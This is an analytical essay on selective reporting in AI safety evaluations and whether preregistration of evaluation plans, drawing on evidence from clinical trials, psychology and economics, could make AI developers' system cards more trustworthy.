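A developer's system card for a new model may omit a test that an earlier card included because the new model did badly on it. The developer may also have found faulty items, replaced the test with a harder one, or decided that the details would be hazardous to publish. Another common reason is saturation, which means that earlier models scored nearly perfectly. This is a weaker reason than it seems, because the next model may do worse. Anthropic's newer models did regress in some conversations about suicide and self-harm.

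A hypothetical example shows how little we can infer from a missing test. Suppose 20% of a developer's safety tests give unwelcome results. An honest developer drops 15% of its tests for technical reasons, regardless of their results. A selective developer does the same, then drops half of the remaining unwelcome results.

| | Honest developer | Selective developer |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all tests dropped | 15% | 23.5% |
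| Tests dropped out of 20 | 3.0 | 4.7 |
| Unwelcome results among the dropped tests | 20% | 49% |

A reader who starts with even odds between the two developers and learns that one particular test has disappeared should raise the probability of selection only to 61%. Counting the dropped tests helps little, because three and five are both unremarkable numbers. The results of the dropped tests help much more, and an auditor who obtained about twenty of them could usually tell the two developers apart. Outsiders can produce those results by running the tests themselves if the model and the benchmark are both public, but not if the test is in-house or the developer never released that version of the model.

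The example also works only if readers know the test exists. If a developer starts an evaluation, dislikes the first results and never mentions it, readers have no earlier card to compare. Researchers in many fields call this the file drawer problem. Machine-learning researchers have named other forms of selection, and each would leave traces in a different kind of record.

| Practice | What the team does | What would reveal it |
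|---|---|---|
| File drawer | Leaves out benchmarks that gave bad results | A list of every evaluation started |
| Prompt hacking | Picks the best prompting method after seeing the scores | Every prompt tried, with its score and time |
| Harness hacking | Picks the testing software that gives the best score | The results from each program |
| Subset hacking | Narrows the benchmark until the model does well | The date when the team fixed the subset, and the scores it had seen by then |
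| Baseline nerfing | Puts less effort into tuning the model used for comparison | The attempts and hours spent on each model |

This list does not show how common each practice is. Some of these practices can also happen by accident. For example, a team that knows its own model well will often find better settings for it than for a competitor's. An anonymous survey of evaluators could give a rough idea of how common each practice is, though evaluators could report only the forking paths they recognized in their own work.

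A complete log of evaluation runs would show, in most cases, whether a developer reported its results selectively. The computers that serve the model could create an entry automatically whenever a test begins, before anyone knows the result. Each entry would need the exact model version, the prompt, scaffold and settings, the scoring rule, the time, and the result or the point at which the team stopped the run. The team would add its reason for any later change or omission. An auditor could then check whether unwelcome results went unpublished more often than welcome ones, and whether the team revised its scoring before or after it saw the first score.

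The auditor would have to compare the log with an independent record of computer use, since a team could otherwise run a trial outside the logged system. The log need not be public. Anthropic gave METR confidential access to sensitive internal data, and an auditor could inspect run logs on similar terms and publish only the counts. Arena is already well placed to audit its own ranking, because it hosts the private tests and reports their scores to the developers. Unless it has deleted the old results, it could check whether Meta and others released the variants that had scored highest.

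## What registration did in medicine and the social sciences

Unlike AI evaluation, medicine has a public list of studies that have been started. The US government opened the registry ClinicalTrials.gov in 2000, and investigators use it to record a trial's purpose, design and planned outcomes. Readers can learn that a trial exists even if its results never appear, and check the published outcomes against the planned ones. Similar registries opened for psychology in 2012 and economics in 2013.

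Researchers have since used these records to study whether registration changes what scientists report. None of the studies described here assigned registration at random, so any difference between registered and unregistered work may have another cause.

### Heart trials before and after registration

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute funded all of them, and each had direct costs of more than $500,000 a year. They recalculated every main result in the same way and split the trials by publication date. All of the later trials were in the registry before publication, but none of the earlier ones were.

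| Effect on the main outcome | 30 trials published before 2000 | 25 trials published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Significant benefit | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No significant effect | 12 (40%) | 22 (88%) |
| Significant harm | 1 (3%) | 1 (4%) |

The proposed explanation is that investigators who have publicly named their main outcome can no longer pick the most successful one afterwards. Seven of the 30 earlier papers did not identify a main outcome. Kaplan and Irvin also found that 12 of the 25 registered trials had a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If the investigators had been free to make those measures their main outcomes, about half of the later trials could have reported a success, which is close to the old rate. This check is informative because it doesn't depend on comparing two periods, but it gives only an upper limit, since nobody knows how many teams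 would have switched outcomes.

Registration and date coincide exactly in these trials, so the data can't separate the effect of registration from the effect of anything else that changed around 2000. Self-selection is not a problem, because every large trial in the later group registered, whether its investigators were careful or not.

Kaplan and Irvin could dismiss some alternative explanations. The later trials did not face tougher comparisons, since 64% of them used a placebo, against 60% of the earlier ones. Industry funding was common in the later trials, but it would have favored positive results. But ordinary heart care had improved, which left less room for a new treatment to help. The institute had also become more involved, and nearly 80% of the later trials ran under cooperative agreements with it. Kaplan and Irvin therefore make no causal claim.

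A rough sort of the trials in their tables suggests that the decline wasn't due to a change in what the trials measured. The earlier trials more often measured intermediate outcomes, such as blood pressure or the width of an artery, which are easier to change than the number of deaths or heart attacks. But among trials whose main outcome was death, heart attack, stroke or a similar event, the share showing a benefit still fell from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21.

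The dates are harder to reconcile with the registration explanation. Eighteen of the 25 later trials received their first funding before 2000, when the registry did not yet exist. Their investigators registered the trials before publishing but cannot have done so before starting. Registration may have stopped them from changing outcomes at the end, but the institute's closer supervision may also have done so.

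Very large trials often fail to show a benefit anyway. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* covers 120 of them, of which 33 (28%) significantly favored the treatment on the main outcome.

Results from other medical comparisons are mixed. *Study preregistration* (Wiseman and Watt, 2026) cites one that found no difference in outcomes between registered and unregistered trials, and two that found larger effects in the unregistered trials. *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2024) mentions an unpublished study of medical journals that began to require registration, which found no change in the distribution of p-values near the significance cutoffs. The same paper also cites Oostrom (2022), who found that registration requirements reduced the advantage drugs have in trials funded by their makers. Registration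 probably reduced selective reporting in some parts of medicine, but it would be a mistake to credit it with the whole fall from 57% to 8%.

### A legal duty to post results

A registry that holds only plans can show that a trial went unreported, but not what it found. A 2007 US law addressed this by requiring results as well. According to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*, sponsors of trials covered by the law must register them within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. They must also post summary results within 12 months of the primary completion date, when investigators collect the last data for the main outcome.

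*Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* compares trials behind US approvals of psychiatric and neurological drugs before and after the law took effect.

| | 101 trials before the law | 41 trials under the law |
|---|---|---|
| Registered | 64% | 100% |
| Results posted in the registry | 10% | 100% |
| Trials without a positive result | 29 | 6 |
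| of these, never published | 10 | 0 |
| of these, published with a misleading interpretation | 7 | 1 |

The increase in posted results is very likely due to the law. The companies could not choose whether it applied to them, and they posted the results of 78% of the covered trials within 30 days of the drug's approval, which suggests they were meeting a deadline. The improvement in journal articles is less certain because only six trials without a positive result remained.

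The share of positive trials in this sample rose from 71% to 85% after the law. This doesn't contradict the heart trials, because the sample contains only drugs that won approval. It shows that a reporting law can succeed without making results less favorable, since its main benefit is that readers can see the unfavorable ones.

Where the law does not apply, posting is much rarer. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that about 90% of trials whose results were due by the registry's standard in October 2020 had no summary results there. Only four of the 1,468 missing sets of results fell under the US law, and neither British nor European rules required the universities to post the others. The comparison with drug companies is imperfect because a company seeking approval has a regulatory department and a strong commercial reason to satisfy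 the regulator, while a university may have neither. Some of the missing results may also have appeared in journals.

A law also needs enforcement and a clear scope. *Assessing compliance to reporting mandates in glioblastoma-related clinical trials* reports that the regulator gained the ability to impose fines through a 2016 rule, nine years after the law. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* notes that the law does not cover most of the registry's more than 500,000 studies, including observational studies and the earliest drug trials.

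*Misreporting of Patient-Relevant and Study Design Elements in Anesthesiology Randomized Controlled Trials* cites earlier research that found 29.5% of trials had disclosed no results four years after completion. Some investigators deliberately left finished trials marked as "ongoing" to avoid the deadline for reporting results.

### When someone compares the plan with the paper

In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) tested whether leading medical journals check papers against the original trial plans. For six weeks in late 2015, they read every trial published in five journals, all listed as endorsing CONSORT, a standard for reporting trials. CONSORT lets investigators change their outcomes after a trial begins, as long as they say so in the paper. They compared each paper with the plan written before the trial started and sent the journal a correction letter whenever they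 found an undeclared change.

| Journal | Trials | Trials with a public protocol from before the start | Planned main outcomes correctly reported | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 86% | 27 of 28 | 20 | 0 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 54% | 18 of 22 | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 13% | 24 of 34 | 20 | 16 |
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 0% | 4 of 9 | 5 | 5 |
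| *BMJ* | 3 | 0% | 1 of 4 | 2 | 2 |
| All five | 67 | 43% | 74 of 97 | 58 | 23 |

Overall, 87% of the trials needed a letter. The investigators had left out or misreported 45% of their planned secondary outcomes and added 365 outcomes without declaring them, an average of 5.4 per trial.

The 87% includes any undeclared change, even a trivial one, and Goldacre and colleagues deliberately did not judge motives or harm to patients. A 2015 review they cite gives better evidence on whether switching misleads readers. It found that across 27 earlier studies, a median of 31% of trials had a discrepancy in a main outcome. Eight of those studies also checked the direction of the change, and switching favored significant results in half of the trials.

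In the table, the journals with more public protocols also reported main outcomes more accurately. Public protocols may encourage honest reporting, or journals that insist on them may be stricter in general. The raters also had fuller documents for those journals, and a vague registry entry can make a paper that followed its plan look as if it departed from it. The pattern is only suggestive, because there are just five journals and two of them contributed only eight trials between them.

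The editors' replies show how a formal check can fail in practice. Editors at the *New England Journal* told the team that any interested reader could compare the documents, a task that had taken the researchers between one and seven hours per trial. *JAMA*'s editors regarded errors in registry entries as more a matter for the people who oversee the registries. Editors at both journals said they lacked the space to report every planned outcome, although the papers they published included new ones. Editors at *Annals* wrote that planning in advance is important but "not an altar at which to worship". That would be a fair reply to a demand that changes be forbidden, but Goldacre and colleagues asked only that authors declare them.

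Some editors complained of errors in the team's own coding. The team acknowledged two mistakes among 756 reported discrepancies.

The duty to post results also lets researchers compare the results in a registry with those in the journal. Talebi, Redberg and Ross (2020), in *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications*, examined late-stage trials published in high-impact journals between January 2016 and June 2017. In 74% of them, at least one result in the journal differed from the one in the registry.

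Psychologists found much the same in their own field. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, collected every article that had earned a "Preregistered" badge in the journal *Psychological Science* between February 2015 and November 2017. Authors received the badge by declaring that they had a public plan, and nobody reviewed the plans. Of the 38 plans, Claesen and colleagues could not reliably locate four and set aside another seven because they lacked basic details, such as a statistical analysis or a sample size. They compared the other 27 with the published studies:

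- Two studies followed their plans completely.
- One departed from its plan and disclosed every deviation.
- The remaining 24 had at least one deviation that the authors had not fully disclosed, most often in the statistical analysis (13 studies) or the rules for excluding data (12).

Many of these deviations were innocent. Claesen and colleagues sent their assessments to the original authors, who explained that reviewers had asked for changes, that the plan contained typing errors, or that a detail had seemed too obvious to report. One team that disclosed its deviation had planned to test 80 children and tested 81 by mistake. The assessors gave vague plans the benefit of the doubt, so a researcher who wrote a precise plan was more likely to be marked down. Badges were also new at the time. Claesen and colleagues cite a review of gambling studies registered between 2017 and 2020, in which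 plans became more specific over time and researchers followed them more closely. Even so, 65% of the studies still had undisclosed deviations.

Larger samples show that the problem extends to the hypotheses themselves. *Selective Hypothesis Reporting in Psychology* compares 459 preregistrations with the articles that followed. About 52% of the studies left out a planned hypothesis, 57% added one, and 18% reversed the direction of a prediction. Van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues separately assessed 300 psychology studies and found that papers departed from their plans mainly in data collection, statistical models and exclusions.

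These counts avoid the causal problem because they compare each study with its own registered plan. But they measure only how often researchers follow their plans and report whether they did, not how large the bias would have been without a plan. Registration also lets readers detect undisclosed changes, which no one could discover in an unregistered study.

### Bare registration and detailed plans

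Studies called "preregistered" differ greatly in how much the researchers committed to in advance. Economists can enter a trial in their association's registry by filling in a few fields, without attaching an analysis plan. Brodeur and colleagues used the fact that plans are optional to separate the effect of registering from the effect of planning. They collected 15,992 test results from 314 articles on randomized trials, published in 15 leading economics journals between 2018 and 2021. Of these articles, 83 counted as preregistered, and 44 of those had a plan.

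Their main method compares how many results narrowly reach the 5% significance threshold with how many narrowly miss it. If researchers report honestly, the two numbers should be about equal. A surplus of results that narrowly reach the threshold suggests that someone nudged results past it or left out those that fell short.

Preregistration alone made almost no difference. The share of results just above the significance threshold was only 2 percentage points lower in preregistered trials than in other trials (p = .45). Among preregistered trials, the share was about 10 points lower in those with an analysis plan than in those without. Brodeur and colleagues also estimated how much more likely significant results were to be published than insignificant ones.

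| Trials | Chance of publication for a significant result, relative to an insignificant one |
|---|---|
| Not preregistered | 1.67 times |
| Preregistered, with or without a plan | 1.65 times |
| Preregistered, without an analysis plan | 2.09 times |
| Preregistered, with an analysis plan | 1.38 times |

Brodeur and colleagues' comparison does not establish that plans work and registration alone doesn't, because economists chose whether to write a plan. In a footnote, the team reports that trials with plans had fewer barely significant results than trials registered without them, but not significantly fewer than unregistered trials. Part of the gap between the two registered groups may therefore come from unusually poor reporting among people who registered without a plan. Brodeur and colleagues suggest, as a question for future research, that some of these people may have wanted the credibility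 of a registration number without the restrictions. The gap also appeared at the 5% significance threshold but not at the 10% one, and the team labels the analysis exploratory because the comparison was not in its own plan.

Many of the registrations could not have constrained researchers much. Brodeur and colleagues counted a trial as preregistered if it was registered before it ended, and only 29 articles met the stricter standard of registration before the trial began. About a third of the results in preregistered articles concerned outcomes that the registration did not mention. Others fell under descriptions as broad as "health outcomes", which would cover almost any outcome in a medical trial.

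### Plans that someone reviews first

Registered reports add a review that can reject a vague plan, and the journal accepts the paper before the results are known, which removes the incentive to find something significant. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary articles that tested hypotheses. The first hypothesis in each paper was supported in 96% of the ordinary articles and 44% of the registered reports.

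The 96% is suspicious even without the comparison. If every hypothesis were true and every study had an 80% chance of detecting the effect, which is a common target, about 80% of the results would be positive. Without selection, psychologists could reach 96% only if nearly all their hypotheses were true and their studies were unusually powerful. The 44% is roughly what honest reporting would produce if half of the hypotheses were true and studies had the same 80% chance of detecting an effect.

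The format may not have caused the whole 52-point difference. Researchers may choose it for their doubtful hypotheses because the journal guarantees publication even if the result is null. That would lower the share of positive results even if nobody reported more honestly. Scheel and colleagues call reduced bias a plausible factor, which seems about right.

Other comparisons help show how much the review matters. Wiseman and Watt summarize several from psychology and add one of their own from parapsychology, the study of alleged psychic abilities. *The Uptake of Preregistration* (Bennett, Blake and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,006 sports science articles from 2024. Some of these studies count only one hypothesis per paper and others count all of them, so percentages can be compared within a row but not between rows.

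| Field and kind of registration | Positive results, registered | Positive results, other studies |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology, registered reports only | 44% | 96% |
| Psychology, registered reports mixed with registry plans | 64% | 79% |
| Psychology, the same mixture in another sample | 48% | 66% |
| Psychology, registry plans only | about 68% | about 68% |
| Sports science, any preregistration | 45.5% | 56.7% |
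| Parapsychology, registry whose staff review the plans | 16% | 46.6% |
| Parapsychology, an early form of registered report, 1976–1992 | 8.4% | 28.4% |

The fourth row contradicts the simple claim that preregistration reduces positive results. Its registered studies had all won a badge or a prize for preregistering, and the comparison studies were on related topics. Larger studies detect true effects more often, so if the researchers who registered also ran larger studies, that could have hidden a real reduction. Otherwise, registering an unreviewed plan made no visible difference to how often results were positive.

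The sports science result is only slightly more encouraging. Bennett and colleagues call the difference of 11 points statistically significant but negligible in practice. That may be a little harsh, since 28% of the preregistered studies found no support for their hypotheses, compared with 15% of the others. But for 69% of the preregistered papers with a hypothesis, the original plan had stated either no hypothesis or a different one, so registration did little to constrain most of them.

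Parapsychology is a useful test of registration because many scientists think there is nothing to find, and if they are right, every positive result is false. Wiseman and Watt studied a registry that opened at the University of Edinburgh in 2012. Its staff review each confirmatory plan for gaps and ambiguities, and almost every submission has needed revision. They post accepted plans publicly, and researchers cannot change or withdraw a plan after testing begins. Wiseman and Watt compared 42 registered experiments with 93 unregistered ones from the same journals. The registered experiments tested 100 hypotheses and supported 16.

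Wiseman and Watt conclude that registries reduce questionable practices only when they involve real scrutiny and transparency. Their results fit that conclusion but can't establish it, because skeptics may be more willing than believers to submit a plan for criticism, and the registered experiments may have been better in other ways. Watt also helped found the registry. Some results were still missing, since eight of the registry's 53 confirmatory studies had yet to be reported and researchers had discontinued another five.

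If psychic abilities do not exist, about 5% of the hypotheses should pass a 5% significance test, so 16% is still too many. Wiseman and Watt note that registration may not prevent flaws such as poor randomization or participants picking up information through ordinary senses.

### Which conditions an AI developer meets

None of these studies covered AI developers, so we can only infer how their findings apply to a company that tests its own model. Registration seems to have worked best where a law required it, the plan was public and permanent, someone with authority compared the plan with the report, and the data were expensive to collect. These conditions often occurred together, particularly in large drug trials, and the evidence cannot show how much each one contributed.

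A public registry is the easiest condition to meet. A developer could deposit a dated plan before its next evaluation without waiting for a law or a new institution. It would have to keep some test items secret, but could still publish the main outcome, the number of attempts and the rule for interpreting the result. If it did only this, the closest precedents would be the psychology studies that earned preregistration badges and the economics studies that used registration alone, where registering had little measurable effect.

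A legal duty to report AI safety evaluations would have to be specific to have the effect seen with drug approvals. The US trial law specifies which trials it covers, which results sponsors must post and when. A general duty to describe safety testing would let a developer choose which evaluations to mention. The law would also have to define when an evaluation begins and ends. Otherwise a company could call an unwelcome run a pilot or leave it unfinished, much as some investigators left their trials "ongoing".

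Drug companies also need a regulator's permission to sell the product, and the regulator expects to see their trials. A developer that publishes its own system card has no equivalent of a journal editor or a drug regulator. Outside evaluators such as METR can do some of the checking if the developer gives them its plans and full results, but someone has to pay for their time. If each evaluation took as long to check as a trial did for Goldacre and colleagues, a system card with 40 evaluations would take 40 to 280 hours. The reviewer would also need the authority to publish a discrepancy over the developer's objection, since two of the five medical journals printed none of the letters they received.

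The analogy is weakest on how hard data are to collect. Patients, hospitals and funders would notice if an investigator ran a heart trial ten times before registering it, but a developer can privately try out most benchmarks first. Some AI tests are harder to rehearse, such as those that need many human participants or weeks of work by hired experts. An outside tester who receives a new model for only a few days also has little opportunity to rehearse. Registration is likely to work better in those cases than for an automated benchmark that the company runs itself.

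Nearly all of this evidence also concerns researchers who wanted a positive result, whereas an AI developer may want a null one. The evidence suggests that strong forms of registration make positive results rarer, but it does not show whether registration would stop a developer from designing a test too weak to find anything. The reviewers of a registered report might catch this, because they can demand a larger sample or a better method before the study begins. A registry that only stores plans would accept the weak test.

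Voluntary registration could also seem more effective than it is, because the developers most willing to register are probably those that already report carefully. Their evaluations would look better than others' even if the plans changed nothing. Brodeur and colleagues warn that in economics, the advantage associated with detailed plans might not last if journals made them compulsory. Researchers who have to write a plan can write a vague one, and so could developers unless a reviewer could send it back.

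## Protocols, institute practice and rules

Senior staff at Britain's AI Security Institute already review its evaluation plans, mainly because a developer may give the institute access to a model only shortly before release, which leaves little time to design a test or find faults in the test. Staff therefore design each evaluation and draft the report on its results before they begin setting up the model, according to the institute's 2024 *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. This gives research directors and outside advisers time to comment.

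The institute describes this as preregistration. Its plan covers:

- the background, including earlier research and the ways in which the model might cause harm
- the methods, including tasks, baselines, scoring, analysis and presentation
- a protocol for elicitation
- the overall form of the results, including the headline statements that staff expect to make

Under the plan, staff choose the final prompts, tool setup and settings once they have the model. This makes sense for tests of dangerous capability, because a prompt that brings out one model's abilities may fail on the next. UK AISI also keeps the tasks it uses for tuning separate from those it scores, so the tuning does not inflate the final result. But this separation doesn't determine how hard staff must try, so a plan would also have to fix the number of attempts or hours.

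In 2024 the institute did not have a complete set of decision rules, but it hoped eventually to define in advance which results would put a model above a capability threshold. Without such a rule, a team can draft its report early and still decide afterwards whether a score of 55% is alarming.

The institute did have a rule for when to test further. Light automated tests take a few days, and a concerning or surprising result leads to one or two weeks of manual work. If that also raises concern, several weeks of expert testing follow. This rule depends on the data, but it errs on the side of caution when a result looks bad. However, a falsely reassuring result in the light tests can end the inquiry, and UK AISI lists such false negatives among its open questions. One remedy would be to manually test a random sample of reassuring results. If a quarter of them were wrong, a sample of four would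 have a 68% chance of including at least one wrong result.

The institute's stated aims do not include letting outsiders compare the plan with the report. The 2024 account does not mention a public deposit, and the posts that UK AISI listed in autumn 2026 present findings, tools, and security and incident updates rather than plans. The international measurement network defines preregistration in almost the same words as the institute's account, and its definition also allows private plans.

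UK AISI's optstop, one of the newer tools, could make a plan's stopping rule more precise. It keeps an evaluation running where uncertainty is high and stops it once the estimates are precise or stable enough. Stopping for precision is much safer than stopping when the result looks good, a practice that Simmons and colleagues simulated. A team should still register a minimum sample and a formula for uncertainty. Under the simplest formula, the standard error is zero if a model refuses all of the first 20 harmful requests, so the test could stop far too early.

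### PREP-Eval, phase by phase

The institute's account contains little guidance on how another team could write such a plan. In *PREP-Eval* (2026), Carro, Burnell and colleagues proposed a full procedure with checklists for each step. They intend it especially for small and medium-sized teams and borrowed its structure from CRISP-DM, a widely used data-mining procedure that dates from the late 1990s.

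| Phase | What the team does |
|---|---|
| 1. Goals and objectives | States the purpose, the system under test and what would count as success; lists its access, budget, staff and risks |
| 2. Evaluation design | Compares the available tests, justifies its choice and specifies the analysis |
| 3. Project plan | Writes the plan (step 3.1) and deposits it with a date (step 3.2) |
| 4. Data collection | Sets up the test, runs pilots, collects the full data and cleans them |
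| 5. Data analysis | Explores the data, carries out the planned analysis, then checks and refines it |
| 6. Conclusions and review | Draws conclusions, decides what to do next and files a final report that explains every deviation (step 6.4) |

Carro and colleagues complain that the largest developers explain little in their system cards about why they chose their benchmarks, or whether they ran others and left them out. The protocol's early phases require a team to state the purpose of the evaluation before choosing what to measure, and to justify a benchmark by its relevance and limitations, not by popularity alone.

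Under the protocol, teams run pilots after registration. If a pilot shows that the judge model misreads refusals, the team can change the judge's instructions but must record the change. Readers can then see what the team believed before it had any data. This benefit is lost if a team runs pilots before step 3.2, and the protocol has no way to detect those early runs.

Even after preregistering, a team using PREP-Eval may revise its analysis and its rules for excluding data as it explores the results at step 5.1, provided it documents the reasons. In the invented refusal test with 30 unusable replies, the team could register a rule that counts them as failures, see a refusal rate of 90%, then drop them and report 94.7%. It would still have followed the protocol if its report explained the change. Readers also need the 90%, so the team should commit to publishing the planned result beside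 any revised one.

The team may deposit its plan publicly, or privately with, for instance, a review board or a secure third party. Carro and colleagues argue that a public plan discourages people from registering a study they have already finished, because reviewers may ask for changes. This deterrent is weaker when the study tests a language model, because the team can often make the changes and rerun everything the same afternoon.

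The protocol also allows repeated cycles, since one evaluation may lead to a new question, or a developer may test several checkpoints of a model during training. Carro and colleagues suggest that the developer specify at the start which tests it will use to track progress and which it will save for the finished model. This safeguard is useful, but a developer that keeps each cycle's plan private could still publish only the cycle that went well. The protocol defers the questions of who should receive the plans and how to handle proprietary information.

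Carro and colleagues illustrate the protocol with six cases. Five are existing studies, on subjects such as fairness among AI agents and a customer-service assistant, and the sixth is a hypothetical choice between two face-recognition systems. They take three cases through all six phases and stop at registration in the other three. One of the complete cases is a 2023 project that searched for prompts that make GPT-3 produce false statements. Its reconstructed plan has a goal of raising the share of false statements from about 30% to above 70% and a roughly estimated timeline of six months.

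These cases show that the form can be used for quite different evaluations. We can't tell from them whether it changes researchers' behavior, because the existing studies were complete before the protocol existed and the success criteria on the form were written after publication.

Carro and colleagues consider the protocol a poor fit for very short timelines, purely exploratory work and routine evaluations whose methods are already standard. They also doubt that it covers everything a large laboratory must do for a frontier model. UK AISI, by contrast, adopted preregistration because its timelines were short. The two positions are compatible if the evaluator writes most of the plan before receiving a model and reuses that plan for later ones. A release-testing team that starts planning only when it receives the model will probably find the checklists too slow.

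### Exact versions, prompts and pilot history

PREP-Eval is general, so it covers some details of language-model testing only briefly. Vaccaro's template for behavioral experiments on AI agents is stricter about the technical setup. Researchers give the exact model version, not just a product name such as "GPT-4", along with the date of access, the sampling settings and the limits on tokens, time and retries. For a model with downloadable weights, they also identify the exact file and any compression.

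Researchers must register the prompts word for word, including the standing instructions and any worked examples. If a judge model scores the replies, they also register its version and prompt, and say what they will do when judges disagree or refuse to answer. They also specify in advance how they will treat refused, malformed or filtered replies. UK AISI leaves the final prompts open, so its practice would not satisfy this template. The approaches differ because Vaccaro wants to test a stated hypothesis about behavior, while the institute wants to find the upper limit of a capability.

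Vaccaro also wants researchers to disclose their pilot history and to confirm that they have not begun collecting data. Nobody can verify either statement from the form alone. Vaccaro accepts that researchers can lie, but argues that a false declaration is riskier than silence, especially if the team later shares its raw outputs. This argument is reasonable for academics, whose colleagues can often rerun the study, but weaker for a company whose model and test items are both private.

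A registered specification may also be arbitrary. Vaccaro proposes registering a set of prompts, models and settings, together with a rule for combining the results, such as taking the average or the worst case. Researchers must then report the whole set. For a safety test, the worst case is often the better choice, because an average can hide one setup in which the model fails badly.

Vaccaro cites Horton and colleagues, who see little benefit in preregistering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. In reply, Vaccaro points to PROSPERO, a registry for systematic reviews of existing research, where rerunning the analysis also costs almost nothing. The comparison shows that researchers in a field can come to expect registered plans even for cheap work, but it doesn't show that registration stops people from privately trying out different analyses first.

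Vaccaro has a stronger reply to those who think publishing the code is enough, because code does not show the prompts and settings the researchers abandoned. Outsiders could search for alternatives, but reviewers rarely have the time, and the original team already knows what it tried.

### A registration for the invented refusal test

The following plan applies these ideas to the benchmark of 600 harmful and 400 harmless requests. The company and all the figures are invented.

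| Field | Registered entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To decide whether the system card may claim that the assistant meets the company's refusal standard |
| Model | The release version, by exact identifier, with the standing instructions of the consumer app |
| Settings | Temperature 1; at most 4,000 tokens; one reply per request; up to two retries after a timeout |
| Items | All 1,000 requests, each sent alone; an outside reviewer holds the full text |
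| Pilot history | Fourteen versions of the judge's instructions, tried on the previous model with 150 other requests; refusal rates ran from 88% to 96%, and the registered version gave 95% |
| Judge | Exact version and full instructions attached |
| Human check | Two people grade 100 random replies without seeing the judge's labels; if they overrule it on more than five, the team corrects the instructions, rescores every reply and publishes both scores |
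| Unusable replies | Count as compliance on harmful requests and as refusal on harmless ones |
| Decision rule | The company may make the claim only if the refusal rate on harmful requests is above 90% and the rate on harmless ones is below 10%, each by a one-sided 95% Wilson bound |
| Planned variants | A second judge model, and the agent product in place of the app; the team publishes both results |
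| Other analyses | Allowed, with the label "exploratory" |
| Runs | The final report lists every run of these requests on this model, including abandoned ones |
| Declaration | Nobody has yet run the release version on these requests |
| Deposit | Public from the date of registration, except for the requests and any examples in the judge's instructions |

Under the decision rule, an assistant must refuse at least 553 of the 600 harmful requests and no more than 30 of the 400 harmless ones. The second condition is needed because an assistant that refused everything would pass the first.

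The choice of formula can also decide whether a model passes. With 552 refusals, the Wilson bound, a standard way to calculate the uncertainty of a percentage, puts the lower limit at 89.98%, so the model fails. The simplest textbook formula puts it at 90.18%, so the model passes. Both are in common use, and a team that had not registered one could choose after seeing the result.

Writing the rule also lets the company check whether the benchmark is large enough. An assistant with a true refusal rate of 94% on harmful requests would meet the harmful-request condition about 97% of the time, but one with a true rate of 92% would meet it slightly less than half the time. If the company expects a rate near 92%, it needs about 1,800 harmful requests to have a 90% chance of passing. Learning this before the test is better than looking for faults in the judge after a narrow failure.

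The pilot history is a reason to be careful with a good result. The team registered judge instructions that had given the previous model one of its more favorable scores, and some of that advantage may carry over to the new model. The team may have had good reasons for its choice, and readers can ask for them. The planned second judge also provides a partial check.

### Reporting standards

Most existing standards cover what an evaluator reports after testing. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the standard for chemical and biological evaluations, has 28 criteria. Its designers refined them with comments from 23 experts in government, companies, universities and civil society. A grader gives a system card one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies.

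Several criteria make selective reporting easier to detect. A developer that runs only part of a benchmark must say how it chose the items. If it changes how an outside benchmark is scored, it must disclose and justify the change. It must also report results under other important conditions, such as different safeguards or tools, or state that it did not test any. A change in how answers are sampled usually doesn't count as a different condition.

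The criteria on advance planning require only disclosure. A developer must say whether it set its score thresholds before the run and whether it registered its interpretation, but it can answer "no" to both and still earn full credit. This fits the standard's purpose, which is to grade the quality of reporting. Its designers warn against using the grade to judge whether a model is safe, and a flawed evaluation can score well if the developer describes it fully.

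STREAM includes a good example of a binding rule. Before running its evaluations, an imaginary developer tells British and American government testers that it will raise the model's risk level if at least three of five conditions hold. One condition is that the model scores above the average human expert on two or more benchmarks, and another is that it improves novices' performance by at least 30 percentage points. The testers can then apply the rule to the results themselves.

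A developer can still leave out an entire benchmark without losing points, because most criteria apply only to the evaluations in the report. The developer should mention other important evidence behind its conclusion, but it decides what is important. The standard therefore protects better against selective reporting within an evaluation than against the omission of whole evaluations.

The international measurement network's July 2026 guidance on automated evaluations, NAAIMES (2026), does not cover the interpretation of results, tests of AI agents or adversarial tests of safeguards. It lists refusal testing as an example of what it excludes, so the invented benchmark falls outside its scope. Many of its practices would still apply to the benchmark, but an evaluator would have to look elsewhere for rules such as how many attacks to try.

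*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a companion post from Canada's industry department (ISED), covers reporting more broadly. It recommends that evaluators at least describe the purpose of the test, the method, the exact system, the limits of the results and any conflicts of interest. It does not recommend a registered plan or a list of every test run, but it does recommend confidence intervals for nearly all evaluations. In its example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% interval of 74% to 89%. As the earlier calculations showed, such an interval does not account for other prompts that the evaluator tried.

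### The case for secrecy

Evaluators cannot publish everything. A biological test may contain instructions that would help someone make a weapon, and a detailed account of a successful attack on a model's safeguards would let others repeat it. ISED therefore distinguishes between what evaluators tell the public, what they share with trusted bodies such as governments, and what they give the developer so that it can fix the problem.

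The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts information in more detail. The forum is an industry body, and its proposal reflects preliminary thinking among its member companies.

| Who may see it | Examples |
|---|---|
| The public | Research question, general methods, models tested, main findings, results on public benchmarks, limitations |
| Trusted networks | Full threat models, detailed methods and analysis, general account of how testers enhanced the model |
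| The developer and others who need it to manage the risk | Specific weaknesses, training data, private test sets |

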